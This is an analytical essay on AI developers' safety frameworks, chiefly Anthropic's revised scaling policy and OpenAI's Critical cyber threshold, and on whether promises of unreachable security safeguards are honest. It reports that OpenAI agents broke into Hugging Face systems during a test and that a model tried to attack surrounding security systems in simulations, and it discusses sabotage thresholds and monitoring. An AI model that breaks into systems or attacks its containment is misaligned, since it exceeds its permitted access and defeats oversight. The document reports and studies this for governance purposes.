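- If Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
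- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund describe the effect as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could relax them if its competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if its competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could in principle lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic writes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether one of these situations applies. A lack of evidence about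 competitors left the strong requirements in place under the old policy, but leaves the weaker ones in place under the new one.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The statement indicates Anthropic's attitude but is not a promise that readers could enforce.

### Plans and recommendations in version 3.4

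Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. No newer version had appeared on the company's policy page by mid-November, when the latest entry was its August risk report (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The policy has a table that lists, for each of four thresholds, Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations to the industry in another.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the whole industry |
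|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and give policymakers proposals for early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at around SL4 |
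| AI has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Argue strongly that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
| AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, monitor all critical development work, test alignment, improve the search for jailbreaks and publish externally reviewed reports | Make the argument for state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and misaligned AI, probably with security at around SL4 |

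Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee it. It makes no similar prediction in the rows on novel weapons and automated research, the two that mention SL4. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Readers can therefore see where Anthropic expects its protection might fall short of what it thinks the industry needs, which was much harder to see while the higher levels were undefined.

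Anthropic's recommendation on automated research covers the insiders it excluded in May 2025. Anthropic asks developers to ensure that employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not significantly increase the danger. It does not include this measure in its own plan.

Even the SL4 recommendation is conditional. Anthropic would set the level according to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so an international agreement could reduce the security it recommends. Without such an agreement, SL4 might be too low, because the recommended argument has to cover theft by the most capable states and RAND designed SL4 to stop only their standard operations.

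The wording of Anthropic's own plan for automated research could also mislead a grader. It begins with "We will" and lists projects the company will "resource and complete", which reads like a binding commitment. But the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, according to a footnote, and several of the projects are non-binding roadmap goals. A grading scheme that rewards firm wording would probably give the company more credit for this passage than the rest of the policy supports.

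### A threshold met in November 2026

Four months after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner found the statement in an amendment, filed on 10 November, to the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. One way to meet the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company did not think it was close to having. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met when it expects the doubling, before observing it, and it did so in this case. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own.

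METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had examined the same question using an unredacted copy of the August risk report. According to Zinner, it calculated from the report's figures that acceleration was by a factor of 1.97, just below the required doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Outsiders cannot check the November decision in the same way, because some of the company's forecasts are confidential.

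The decision makes the difference between the two columns matter in practice. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point should probably have security at around SL4. Public evidence suggests that Anthropic itself does not. But its own plan requires it only to carry out the security research, monitoring and alignment work in the table and report on them, so it can keep developing models without SL4 and not break any commitment in the policy. Under the old policy, the company would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, pause, or invoke the escape clause.

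The competitor commitments could still require a delay, but only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that every close competitor has contained its risks. Neither condition holds if competitors are close behind and poorly protected. The missing safeguards matter most in that situation, which is also the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He nevertheless argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this is a statement of intent, and the company's policy contains no matching rule.

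### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The first version, from 2023, had four levels of risk, and the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only High and Critical. A High rating triggers defined types of protection, such as security controls and, in some areas, safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published at the time, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Anthropic had likewise defined a level of danger in 2023 and postponed deciding what would make it acceptable.

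OpenAI had to answer that question in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. The pause affected some training for Astra, an upcoming model, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in.

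On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

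Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. It added that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The delays that followed affected only part of OpenAI's work. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of tasks were still paused, as was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Smaller runs continued, as did Astra work that met the new requirements. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

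OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had rated that high, and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were switched off, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

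This was a rare but imperfect test of a stop rule, because the break-in, rather than the Critical rating, caused the two-week pause. The framework's influence is clearer after 7 August, when OpenAI held back work on Astra based on only a preliminary assessment. That was the cautious way to handle an uncertain threshold, and the company lost time and computing power as a result.

But OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model required while that model was waiting, and then judged for itself that it had met the requirement. Outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the result with. The final safeguards may well have been appropriate, but OpenAI may also have settled on those it could finish in a few weeks, and its public account does not rule this out.

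The episode also involved safeguards that were within reach. Better isolation, monitoring and refusal training took weeks of work and a good deal of computing, but required no scientific breakthrough or government help. OpenAI's behaviour is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a short delay, but poor evidence of what the company would do if the missing safeguard were SL5 and the delay might last for years. When OpenAI explained which risks its Critical safeguards had to address, it named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It did not name theft of the weights, although its measures of 7 August had included stronger protection for them.

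Anthropic's argument about collective action also looks a little different after August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said that month it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI slowed down the same month without an agreement that others would do the same, and it was training at full scale again within weeks. A developer can evidently pause alone for a short time and remain at the frontier. Anthropic's concern was about much longer pauses, which nobody has tried.

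OpenAI announced on 18 August that it is rewriting its framework as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI says it wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training and reflect future models' capabilities. If that version specifies what a Critical model requires, graders will be able to assess those requirements before the next such model arrives.

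### Recommended levels and shared limits

Google DeepMind avoids a binding promise on the highest security levels in another way, by only recommending RAND levels in its framework. It and Anthropic now recommend roughly the same level, SL4, for automated AI research. The recommendation sets a specific standard, whereas OpenAI left its Critical response undefined, but it does not commit Google DeepMind to stopping if it lacks SL4.

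Developers have also begun to propose limits that would apply to all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that labs agree on limits to AI capability and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Amodei's proposals for legislation, published the same month, include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A shared limit would answer Anthropic's main objection to stopping, because a developer waiting for a safeguard would not be waiting alone. The labs would still have to agree in advance on what counts as adequate, and OpenAI had not defined this for its own Critical threshold before Astra reached it.

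## Do aspirational safeguards guide research and signal intent?

Under GovAI's rubric, a developer could improve its feasibility grade by deleting SL5 from its framework. The company's security would stay the same, and readers would know less about what protection it thinks its models need. Graders therefore have good reason to hesitate before marking down an ambitious safeguard.

Defenders of ambitious safeguards make four claims, and the evidence for them varies considerably. They say these safeguards show readers what adequate safety would require, and give researchers a direction and managers a reason to spend money. They also say the safeguards signal to staff, competitors and regulators that the developer takes the danger seriously, and make it harder for the developer to set its standards by what is convenient.

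### Stating what safety would require

Suppose a developer believes that a model able to automate AI research needs SL5, but expects to have only SL3 when it trains one. If its framework mentions only SL3, a legislator could reasonably conclude that SL3 is enough. Mentioning SL5 as well lets the legislator see the gap and ask what would close it, such as government vetting of staff or an agreement among developers to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, wants the company's recommendations to the industry to be rules that governments could adopt and enforce if political support for regulation suddenly grew. A list of what companies can already do would be of little use for this purpose.

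The worry about convenience is also realistic. A grader who marked down safeguards for being difficult, and ignored whether they were adequate, would have given Anthropic a better grade for making its higher safety levels easy to meet, an option the company rejected.

Both arguments are strong, but they justify stating a safeguard, which a developer can do without promising it. A legislator learns about the gap just as well from a recommendation, and Anthropic's recommendations to the industry now serve this purpose. Defending the promise itself requires showing that making it changes what people do.

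### Why Karnofsky accepted targets that looked out of reach

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of AI safety frameworks. He hoped a company that had publicly called a safeguard necessary would try very hard to have it ready. He also hoped governments could later require practices that companies had already tried, and that developers would come to agree about the risks. He writes that getting companies to pause on their own was never a core goal.

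He gives three reasons for accepting targets that looked unachievable. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve, and would object to anything unrealistic. He thought that some safeguards might prove achievable, because nobody knew how soon powerful AI would arrive and the industry was progressing quickly. Protecting weights from state attackers did seem unachievable to him if powerful AI came very soon, but he thought developers should still first agree that such protection was desirable, then work towards it, and eventually "figure something out" if time ran short and no regulation had arrived.

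The assumption about companies looks the weakest. Anthropic had left its higher levels largely undefined, so its engineers had little specific to object to. A company also has little reason to oppose an ambitious target that will earn it goodwill years before it has to deliver anything. Karnofsky's hope that hard safeguards would become feasible has held up better, judging by Anthropic's progress on isolated networks during 2026.

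The plan to figure something out later depended on companies being able to revise their targets easily. Karnofsky says he did not expect people to treat the targets as hard commitments that would be very difficult to change, and that he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had.

### What happened inside Anthropic

Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks are the best evidence that a public target can direct research. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like its framework. Researchers prioritised the classifiers used in these defences largely because the framework created pressure for them.

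Besides inventing the classifiers, the company needed engineers to build them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that outside platforms offering Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky says the framework made it clear to everyone that the company had chosen this goal, and gave one senior official the job of following it across departments. He is unsure whether these particular defences were worth the effort, but he is more confident that the framework made the effort happen.

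The ASL-3 target had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the target required. Some thought it included stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such insiders, and he thinks the company would probably have met that lower standard even without the new data limits.

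He writes that the urgency disappeared with ASL-4. The goals were "daunting and abstract", and staff seemed able either to attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of money and effort, or to improve security a little at a time and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

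He concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. When he runs five kilometres, for example, he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. He adds that a target should be worth reaching in a wide range of circumstances, since a company can work hard on a safeguard that turns out to matter less than something it neglected.

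Anthropic applied this idea in its roadmap. One goal is to start "moonshot R&D" projects that investigate unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of security. The company may never reach those levels, but it can start the projects, and outsiders can check whether it did.

This is one insider's account, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so he had a stake in concluding that the old targets worked badly. There is also no comparison case, such as a similar company that set a precise SL4 target and kept working towards it. Besides being easier to meet, ASL-3 was fairly well defined and had a close deadline, while ASL-4 was vague and distant. Vagueness alone could have made the work feel less urgent, and in that case the remedy would be a more detailed target at the same level. The US car-emission standards of 1970 also set a target beyond existing technology,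 but they had the force of law, which a company's own roadmap lacks.

### Stretch goals

Management researchers have studied a similar problem as "stretch goals". Sitkin's lecture slides, *Stretch Goals*, define these as goals that seem impossible given an organisation's current practices, skills and knowledge. They are both extremely difficult and extremely novel, so nobody knows how to achieve them. SL5 is difficult enough to qualify, but it is less novel than the definition requires because RAND listed measures that needed no new research.

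In theory, the effect of such a goal depends on the adopting organisation's recent performance and slack, meaning spare resources. In *The paradox of stretch goals*, Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) argue that a successful organisation with plenty of slack can experiment and learn from failure, while a struggling one is more likely to react with fear, quick fixes and chaotic change. Yet struggling organisations are more likely to adopt stretch goals, because they are looking for a dramatic recovery. See, Miller and Sitkin (2023) concluded in a review, *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?*, that these goals are valuable only for organisations with both strong recent performance and slack, and tend to demotivate people elsewhere.

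The leading AI developers have performed well and have a lot of money, which may count in their favor as candidates, but slack also includes spare staff. Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks because it needed the same staff for ordinary security, which suggests it had few skilled people to spare. Developers further behind probably have even fewer. SaferAI's researchers noted that these developers may also find ambitious promises easier to publish, which is close to the paradox that Sitkin and colleagues described.

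Experiments have tested the effect on performance more directly. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) asked people to run a simulated start-up airline. Each quarter, players set aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the amount of service to offer. An airline that grew faster than it could train staff gave poor service, lost customers and could go bankrupt.

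In one experiment, 134 managers on an executive MBA course played in 50 teams, of which the researchers analysed 39. In the other, 59 students played alone and earned small bonuses for meeting their goals. The researchers randomly assigned each team or student a moderate or a stretch profit goal. The moderate goal was the middle of the results from earlier trials, and the stretch goal was the level only the top tenth had reached. For the managers, these goals were $60 million and $315 million over ten simulated years. Everyone played the ten years three times, and the researchers compared results from the last round.

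Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with a stretch goal reached it or came close. Stretch goals did not significantly raise average or median profits in either experiment, but they made the results much more uneven. Among students with the stretch goal, the top fifth earned an average of about $953 million, while the others averaged about $120 million. Students with the moderate goal averaged $149 million.

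Gary and colleagues also asked the students to rate their commitment to their goals from 0 to 10. By the last round, commitment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0 among those with the stretch goal and risen slightly, from 5.8 to 6.1, among those with the moderate one. Many students who fell far behind settled for a lower goal of their own or concentrated on avoiding bankruptcy. Karnofsky similarly describes staff turning to incremental work when ASL-4 seemed hopeless.

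However, the experiments give some support to the claim about research. Students with the stretch goal made large changes to their strategy more often, so the goal made them search more widely, though most found nothing better.

Whether a few big successes justify many failures depends on who benefits from the successes. Gary and colleagues point out that a venture capital fund can profit from a handful of winners even if most of its companies fail. Safeguard research could work the same way. If one developer found and published a cheap way to run an isolated network, every other developer could use it. But a state that wants a dangerous model can steal it from whichever capable developer has the weakest security, so a single company at SL5 would not solve the problem. Stretch goals are therefore easier to defend for research on SL5 than for the protection each company plans to have in place.

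An airline game is a limited guide to AI security. Some players in the earlier trials had reached the stretch goal, but no developer can deliver an unreachable safeguard in time, so the discouraging effect could be stronger for AI developers. But security staff who believe they are preventing a catastrophe may stay committed longer than students playing for a few dollars.

### What a distant promise costs today

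A promise that motivates poorly can still be useful evidence of the developer's intentions, but only if it burdens a developer that does not mean it more than one that does. Otherwise both kinds of developer will make it, and outsiders will learn nothing from it.

Two companies could promise SL5 for a model they expect to build in three years, one because it intends to deliver and the other because it wants good publicity. To make the promise today, each needs only a few paragraphs and some legal advice. The companies begin to look different only when the promise requires them to spend money, delay a model or admit failure.

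A small calculation shows when the prospect of failure would deter the insincere company. Let B be what it gains from making the promise now. Let p be the chance that it builds the model while the promise is still in force, q the chance that outsiders then notice the missing safeguard, and L the loss it would suffer if they did. It has reason to stay silent only if

p × q × L > B.

If p were one half and q one fifth, for example, the loss would have to be more than ten times the gain. A distant threshold makes p smaller because it gives the company more time to rewrite its framework. For weight security, q is smaller because companies rarely disclose how well they protect their weights.

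If the safeguard is unreachable, the signal is even weaker. The sincere company will also lack SL5 when its model is ready, so unless it stops, it will suffer the same loss as the insincere one. Outsiders can't tell from the two failures alone which company tried. They would learn more from what each company had spent by then on specialist staff, secure buildings or hardware that takes years to develop. OpenAI's costly delays to Astra in August 2026 were informative for this reason.

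The promise may also affect employees, who can cite public documents in internal arguments. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky often heard colleagues object to proposed changes by pointing out that the company would have to explain them in the next update. The report described protections that already existed, so any weakening was easy to identify, but a promise about distant safeguards gives employees less to cite.

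Competitors also seem to respond to working safeguards. Anthropic says one success of its framework is that some other companies have introduced classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. It gives no comparable example for its higher safety levels, which it had not built.

Regulators are probably the hardest audience to persuade with a promise alone. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether developers can adopt a practice without losing much speed, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. He still thinks ambitious recommendations are worth publishing in case the politics change. He accepts that regulators might dismiss them as empty talk from companies that don't plan to follow them, or might conclude that companies can't manage the risk without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

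### Embarrassment and aspirational talk

The usual reply is that setting a public goal may demand nothing of a company today, but missing it later would be embarrassing. From the beginning, Karnofsky expected companies to work to avoid falling visibly short of a standard they had linked to safety, and he never thought their commitments had to be unbreakable. He expects Anthropic's roadmap to work the same way, through public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. He admits that these incentives are weaker than the prospect of having to stop training new models, and that it is an open question whether they will be enough.

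In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), the corporate communication scholars Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen make a broader version of this argument about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the commitments that companies make on matters such as the environment and human rights. They argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions, which most writers treat as a problem to eliminate, can lead to improvement even if the company never fully lives up to its words. In their view, talk is itself a kind of action because it creates expectations that other people can use.

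They later explained how this might happen in *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), which describes research on banks that adopted voluntary standards called the Equator Principles. By announcing their ideals, the banks exposed themselves to pressure from activists, journalists, regulators and their own employees, and could gradually become bound by what they had said. The researchers who studied the banks called this "creeping commitment". The paper also cites a study finding that food companies in Ireland worked harder on their goals partly because they feared failing in public.

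The argument depends on conditions that a company may not meet. Christensen and colleagues say that senior, recognised representatives should announce the aspiration publicly, and that critical audiences must press for action. They also warn of "aspirational inflation", in which people hear so many ambitious claims that they stop expecting any of them to matter.

Talk can even take the place of action. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), by the same three scholars, discusses Nils Brunsson's argument that organisations often use talk in one direction to compensate for action in the other. For example, a company might set up a council on gender equality and then put off acting on it because everyone feels reassured. Christensen and colleagues think Brunsson underestimates how talk can lead to action over time, but they acknowledge that risk, noting that several chocolate makers pledged support for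 ending child slavery while still depending on child labour for cheap cocoa from West Africa.

Employees may lose patience with aspirational promises before outsiders do. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes how managers' idealistic talk can attract employees' attention at first but lead them to disengage if managers keep repeating it while practice stays the same. This would be a serious loss for an AI developer, because its safety staff are among the people most likely to hold it to its promises.

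The best evidence on embarrassment comes from climate targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these companies, 61% reported meeting their targets, 9% failed, and the remaining 31% stopped mentioning their targets without disclosing the result. Some of that last group had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But among the dropped targets whose results the researchers could work out from published emissions, 63% would have been failures.

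The media reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had already admitted it in their own reports. The researchers found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, shareholder proposals or rating agencies' environmental scores. However, the companies' media coverage and environmental scores had improved when they first announced the targets.

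Public embarrassment did seem to matter. Two of the three companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had headlines about their missed targets. Their share prices then fell about 4% and 6% below what the researchers would have expected, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that companies have an incentive to keep quiet about failure, since only those that admitted it attracted attention. More broadly, Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them silently.

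AI developers probably face more embarrassment than most of these companies did. There are only a few of them at the frontier, and critics noticed Anthropic's rewrite immediately. But that rewrite changed a public document. A company could much more easily keep a missed security goal to itself, and outsiders would mostly depend on its own reports, as they did with climate targets.

The rating agencies in the study did much the same job as graders of safety frameworks. They raised a company's score when it announced a target and did not significantly lower it when the company missed the target. A grader who gives credit for an SL5 promise and never checks whether the developer kept it would likewise reward the developer for promising without penalizing it for failing.

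## Is it dishonest to promise a safeguard that cannot be built?

A company that wins praise for a target and then misses it may only have been unlucky. Dishonesty is a more serious charge, and it depends mainly on what the company believed when it made the promise. A critic who calls a developer dishonest for promising SL5 has to show that the developer led readers to believe something it did not believe itself or had no good reason to believe. A later failure to deliver does not show this. Nor does the fact that SL5 was out of reach, because the developer may have sincerely thought it was achievable.

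### What makes a promise sincere

The philosopher John Searle listed conditions for promising in his 1969 book *Speech Acts*. As Mendoza explains in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising*, Searle's sincerity condition is that the speaker intends to do the promised act, which includes believing that the act is possible. A company can therefore sincerely promise SL5 if it wrongly thinks SL5 is possible, but not if it thinks SL5 is impossible. Mendoza criticises Searle's list because a speaker can meet the sincerity condition and still be unable to do what they promised. A grader who has judged SL5 infeasible has therefore learned very little about the developer's honesty.

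Searle's condition is also easy to meet. A company could believe SL5 has a one-in-twenty chance of being ready on time, work hard on it, and still count as sincere. But anyone who had read "SL5 will be in place" would feel misled if they learned those odds.

Berislav Marušić sets a higher standard in *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), where he argues that a sincere promiser must believe they will do what they promise. He points out that "I promise to do it" and "I will do it, I promise" make the same promise. The longer version plainly asserts "I will do it", and nobody can sincerely assert what they do not believe. Moderate confidence is not enough, since someone who thinks a friend's train has a two-in-three chance of arriving on time cannot sincerely say that it will.

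### Promising against the evidence

This higher standard creates a problem, because people often make promises they have good reason to think they may not keep. Couples make wedding vows knowing the divorce rate. People promise to quit smoking although most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often eight to ten. People who believed only what the evidence supported could not make these promises sincerely.

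In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) defends some of these promises. He argues that when something is up to a person, they can settle whether it will happen by deciding what to do, without having to predict their own behaviour from statistics. A bride with good reasons to stay married can rationally believe that she will, even though her wedding photographer, who knows the same divorce rate, should doubt it.

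A developer can't use this defence for SL5 just by saying that it has decided to protect its weights at that level and that outsiders' forecasts are irrelevant. The defence covers only what is up to the speaker, which for Marušić means that the only way to fail is to stop trying. A smoker fails to quit only by smoking again, whereas an applicant to Yale Law School can do everything right and still lose to stronger candidates. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, he said that the commitments he wants to defend are typically commitments to resist temptation.

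A company can't guarantee SL5 through effort alone, just as an applicant can't guarantee admission to law school. It can still lack a specialised chip, a government clearance or a reliable way to detect poisoned data, so it has to base its belief that SL5 will be ready on ordinary evidence.

Marušić allows speakers to set some possibilities aside if everyone understands that they are doing so. A person who promises a lifelong marriage is not guaranteeing that their spouse won't leave, and the guests know this. A developer whose SL5 promise depends on government help should write that condition down. Some readers might understand it without being told, but many would not, and whether the government will help is one of the main things they need to know.

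A stop rule is easier to defend. A company controls whether it trains a model, much as a smoker controls whether they smoke. Competitors and investors may tempt it to continue, but they do not make stopping impossible. On this view, a developer can sincerely promise to wait for SL5, even if outsiders doubt that the developer will wait, but it cannot sincerely promise that SL5 will arrive. The comparison with a smoker is imperfect because the executives who make a company's promise may leave before their successors have to keep it.

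Other philosophers are less lenient. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, argues that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, thinks it depends on the source of the doubt, but draws almost the opposite line from Marušić. In Liberman's view, a person can doubt outside events and still be fully committed. For example, a farmer who promises his farm to his daughter is fully committed even though the government may seize the land for a highway, and he does not deceive her because she knows about the risk. Doubts about one's own willpower are worse, because a person who expects to give in to temptation is either not fully committed or not realistic.

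By this standard, a developer could promise SL5 despite doubts about government help, as long as readers knew of the doubts and the developer still had realistic grounds to think it would succeed. It could not promise to stop if it already expected to give in to competition. Liberman and Marušić therefore disagree about stop rules, but both give a developer reason not to present SL5 as certain when reaching it depends on other people.

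### Promising to try

In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) recommend a more modest promise. They imagine an Olympic luger whose young daughter asks her to promise a gold medal. The luger is completely committed, but she cannot control how well her rivals perform, so she promises to try. D'Cruz and Kalef think responsible people do this because a promise invites others to rely on it. If a friend with an unreliable car promises only to try to meet you at the station, you know to have another way home. Likewise, a legislator who reads that a company will try to reach SL5 but may not have it in time can prepare for a powerful model with weaker protection.

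But a promise to try can also be a way of avoiding commitment. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. Nothing prevents him from holding it, so the word "try" suggests an obstacle that doesn't exist. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, similarly objects that when an act is entirely up to the speaker, promising to try makes a choice not to do it look like bad luck. A developer can therefore honestly write "We will try to reach SL5", but "we will try not to train the model without SL5" is evasive because the developer decides whether to train.

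### Three ways to write the same ambition

Whether an SL5 promise is honest depends on what the developer believes and how it words the promise. The table assumes the framework has no stop rule, since a developer that really means to wait can keep its promise without reaching SL5.

| What the developer believes | What it writes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 cannot be ready before the model | "SL5 will be in place" | Dishonest |
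| SL5 might be ready, but this is uncertain | "SL5 will be in place" | Misleading, and worse the lower the odds |
| SL5 might be ready, but this is uncertain | "We are working towards SL5, but it depends on government vetting and may be late" | Honest, even if SL5 never arrives |

The first two developers write the same sentence, so a grader who has only the framework cannot tell them apart. Other evidence can help. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, so a developer that has promised it since then should be able to explain why it is more optimistic. It may have a good explanation, and D'Cruz and Kalef accept that someone whose plan differs from the ones that usually fail may have better evidence about their chances than outsiders do. If the developer never gives its reasons, readers are entitled to discount its confidence, but its silence alone doesn't prove that it was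 lying.

A promise that was honest when written can also become misleading later. A safety framework stays on a company's website for months or years, and people keep relying on it. If the company's engineers conclude that SL5 will not be ready, leaving the promise unchanged misleads everyone who reads it from then on. The company therefore has a duty to correct the promise as well as to write it honestly.

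### Did Anthropic mislead its readers?

The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is mostly about its old commitment to pause. Anthropic could have kept that commitment by stopping, so the difficulty of building SL4 or SL5 is not a defence against the charge that it misled people about whether it would pause.

Some of the evidence against the company comes from private conversations. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to the mast", and that the critic should hold the company to it. The employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause. Outsiders cannot check these recollections. Karnofsky guessed that there was at least some truth in such claims, but was surprised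 by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what.

Critics also object to Anthropic's power to revise the policy. One argued that if the company's leaders could change the text whenever they thought pausing was a bad idea, then pausing really depended on their opinion at the time, and the company had never committed itself to it. The critic thought Anthropic should, to be honest, have said that it currently intended to follow the policy but was making no promises about the future.

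This objection has some force. Normally only the recipient of a promise can release the speaker from it. A company that keeps the right to release itself has announced a plan, which is weaker than a promise but can still be informative. One defender of the policy replied that the text had made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later change it was a separate matter. Karnofsky also disputes that the company could rewrite the policy at will, because the new version took him a year of hard work.

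Karnofsky's main reply is that escape clauses were always part of the idea. They were, but this defends the later versions of Anthropic's policy better than the first, whose clause covered only an extreme emergency. Someone who read the first version in 2023 had no reason to think that ordinary competition would release Anthropic from its commitment. METR also advised in 2023 that a company using an escape clause should tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to make such an announcement. Karnofsky now thinks METR's advice overestimated how clearly tests would reveal the danger.

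Karnofsky relies partly on the escape clause, but he also writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing on its own. Williams and Freund add that the company failed to correct that impression. According to Liberman, it is generally wrong to knowingly let people form false beliefs about things that matter to them, even if you tell them nothing false.

A change to the text also raises doubts about how serious the commitment was. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that an early version of the policy committed Anthropic to plan for a pause and to manage its finances so that it could afford one. By March 2025 Anthropic had removed this commitment. Marušić argues that people who have seriously decided to do something plan for it, as when a smoker who has decided to quit moves a restaurant booking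 to the non-smoking section. Anthropic may, however, have kept planning for a pause in private.

Anthropic probably misled some people about how binding its commitment was. The evidence that its leaders never meant to keep it is much weaker.

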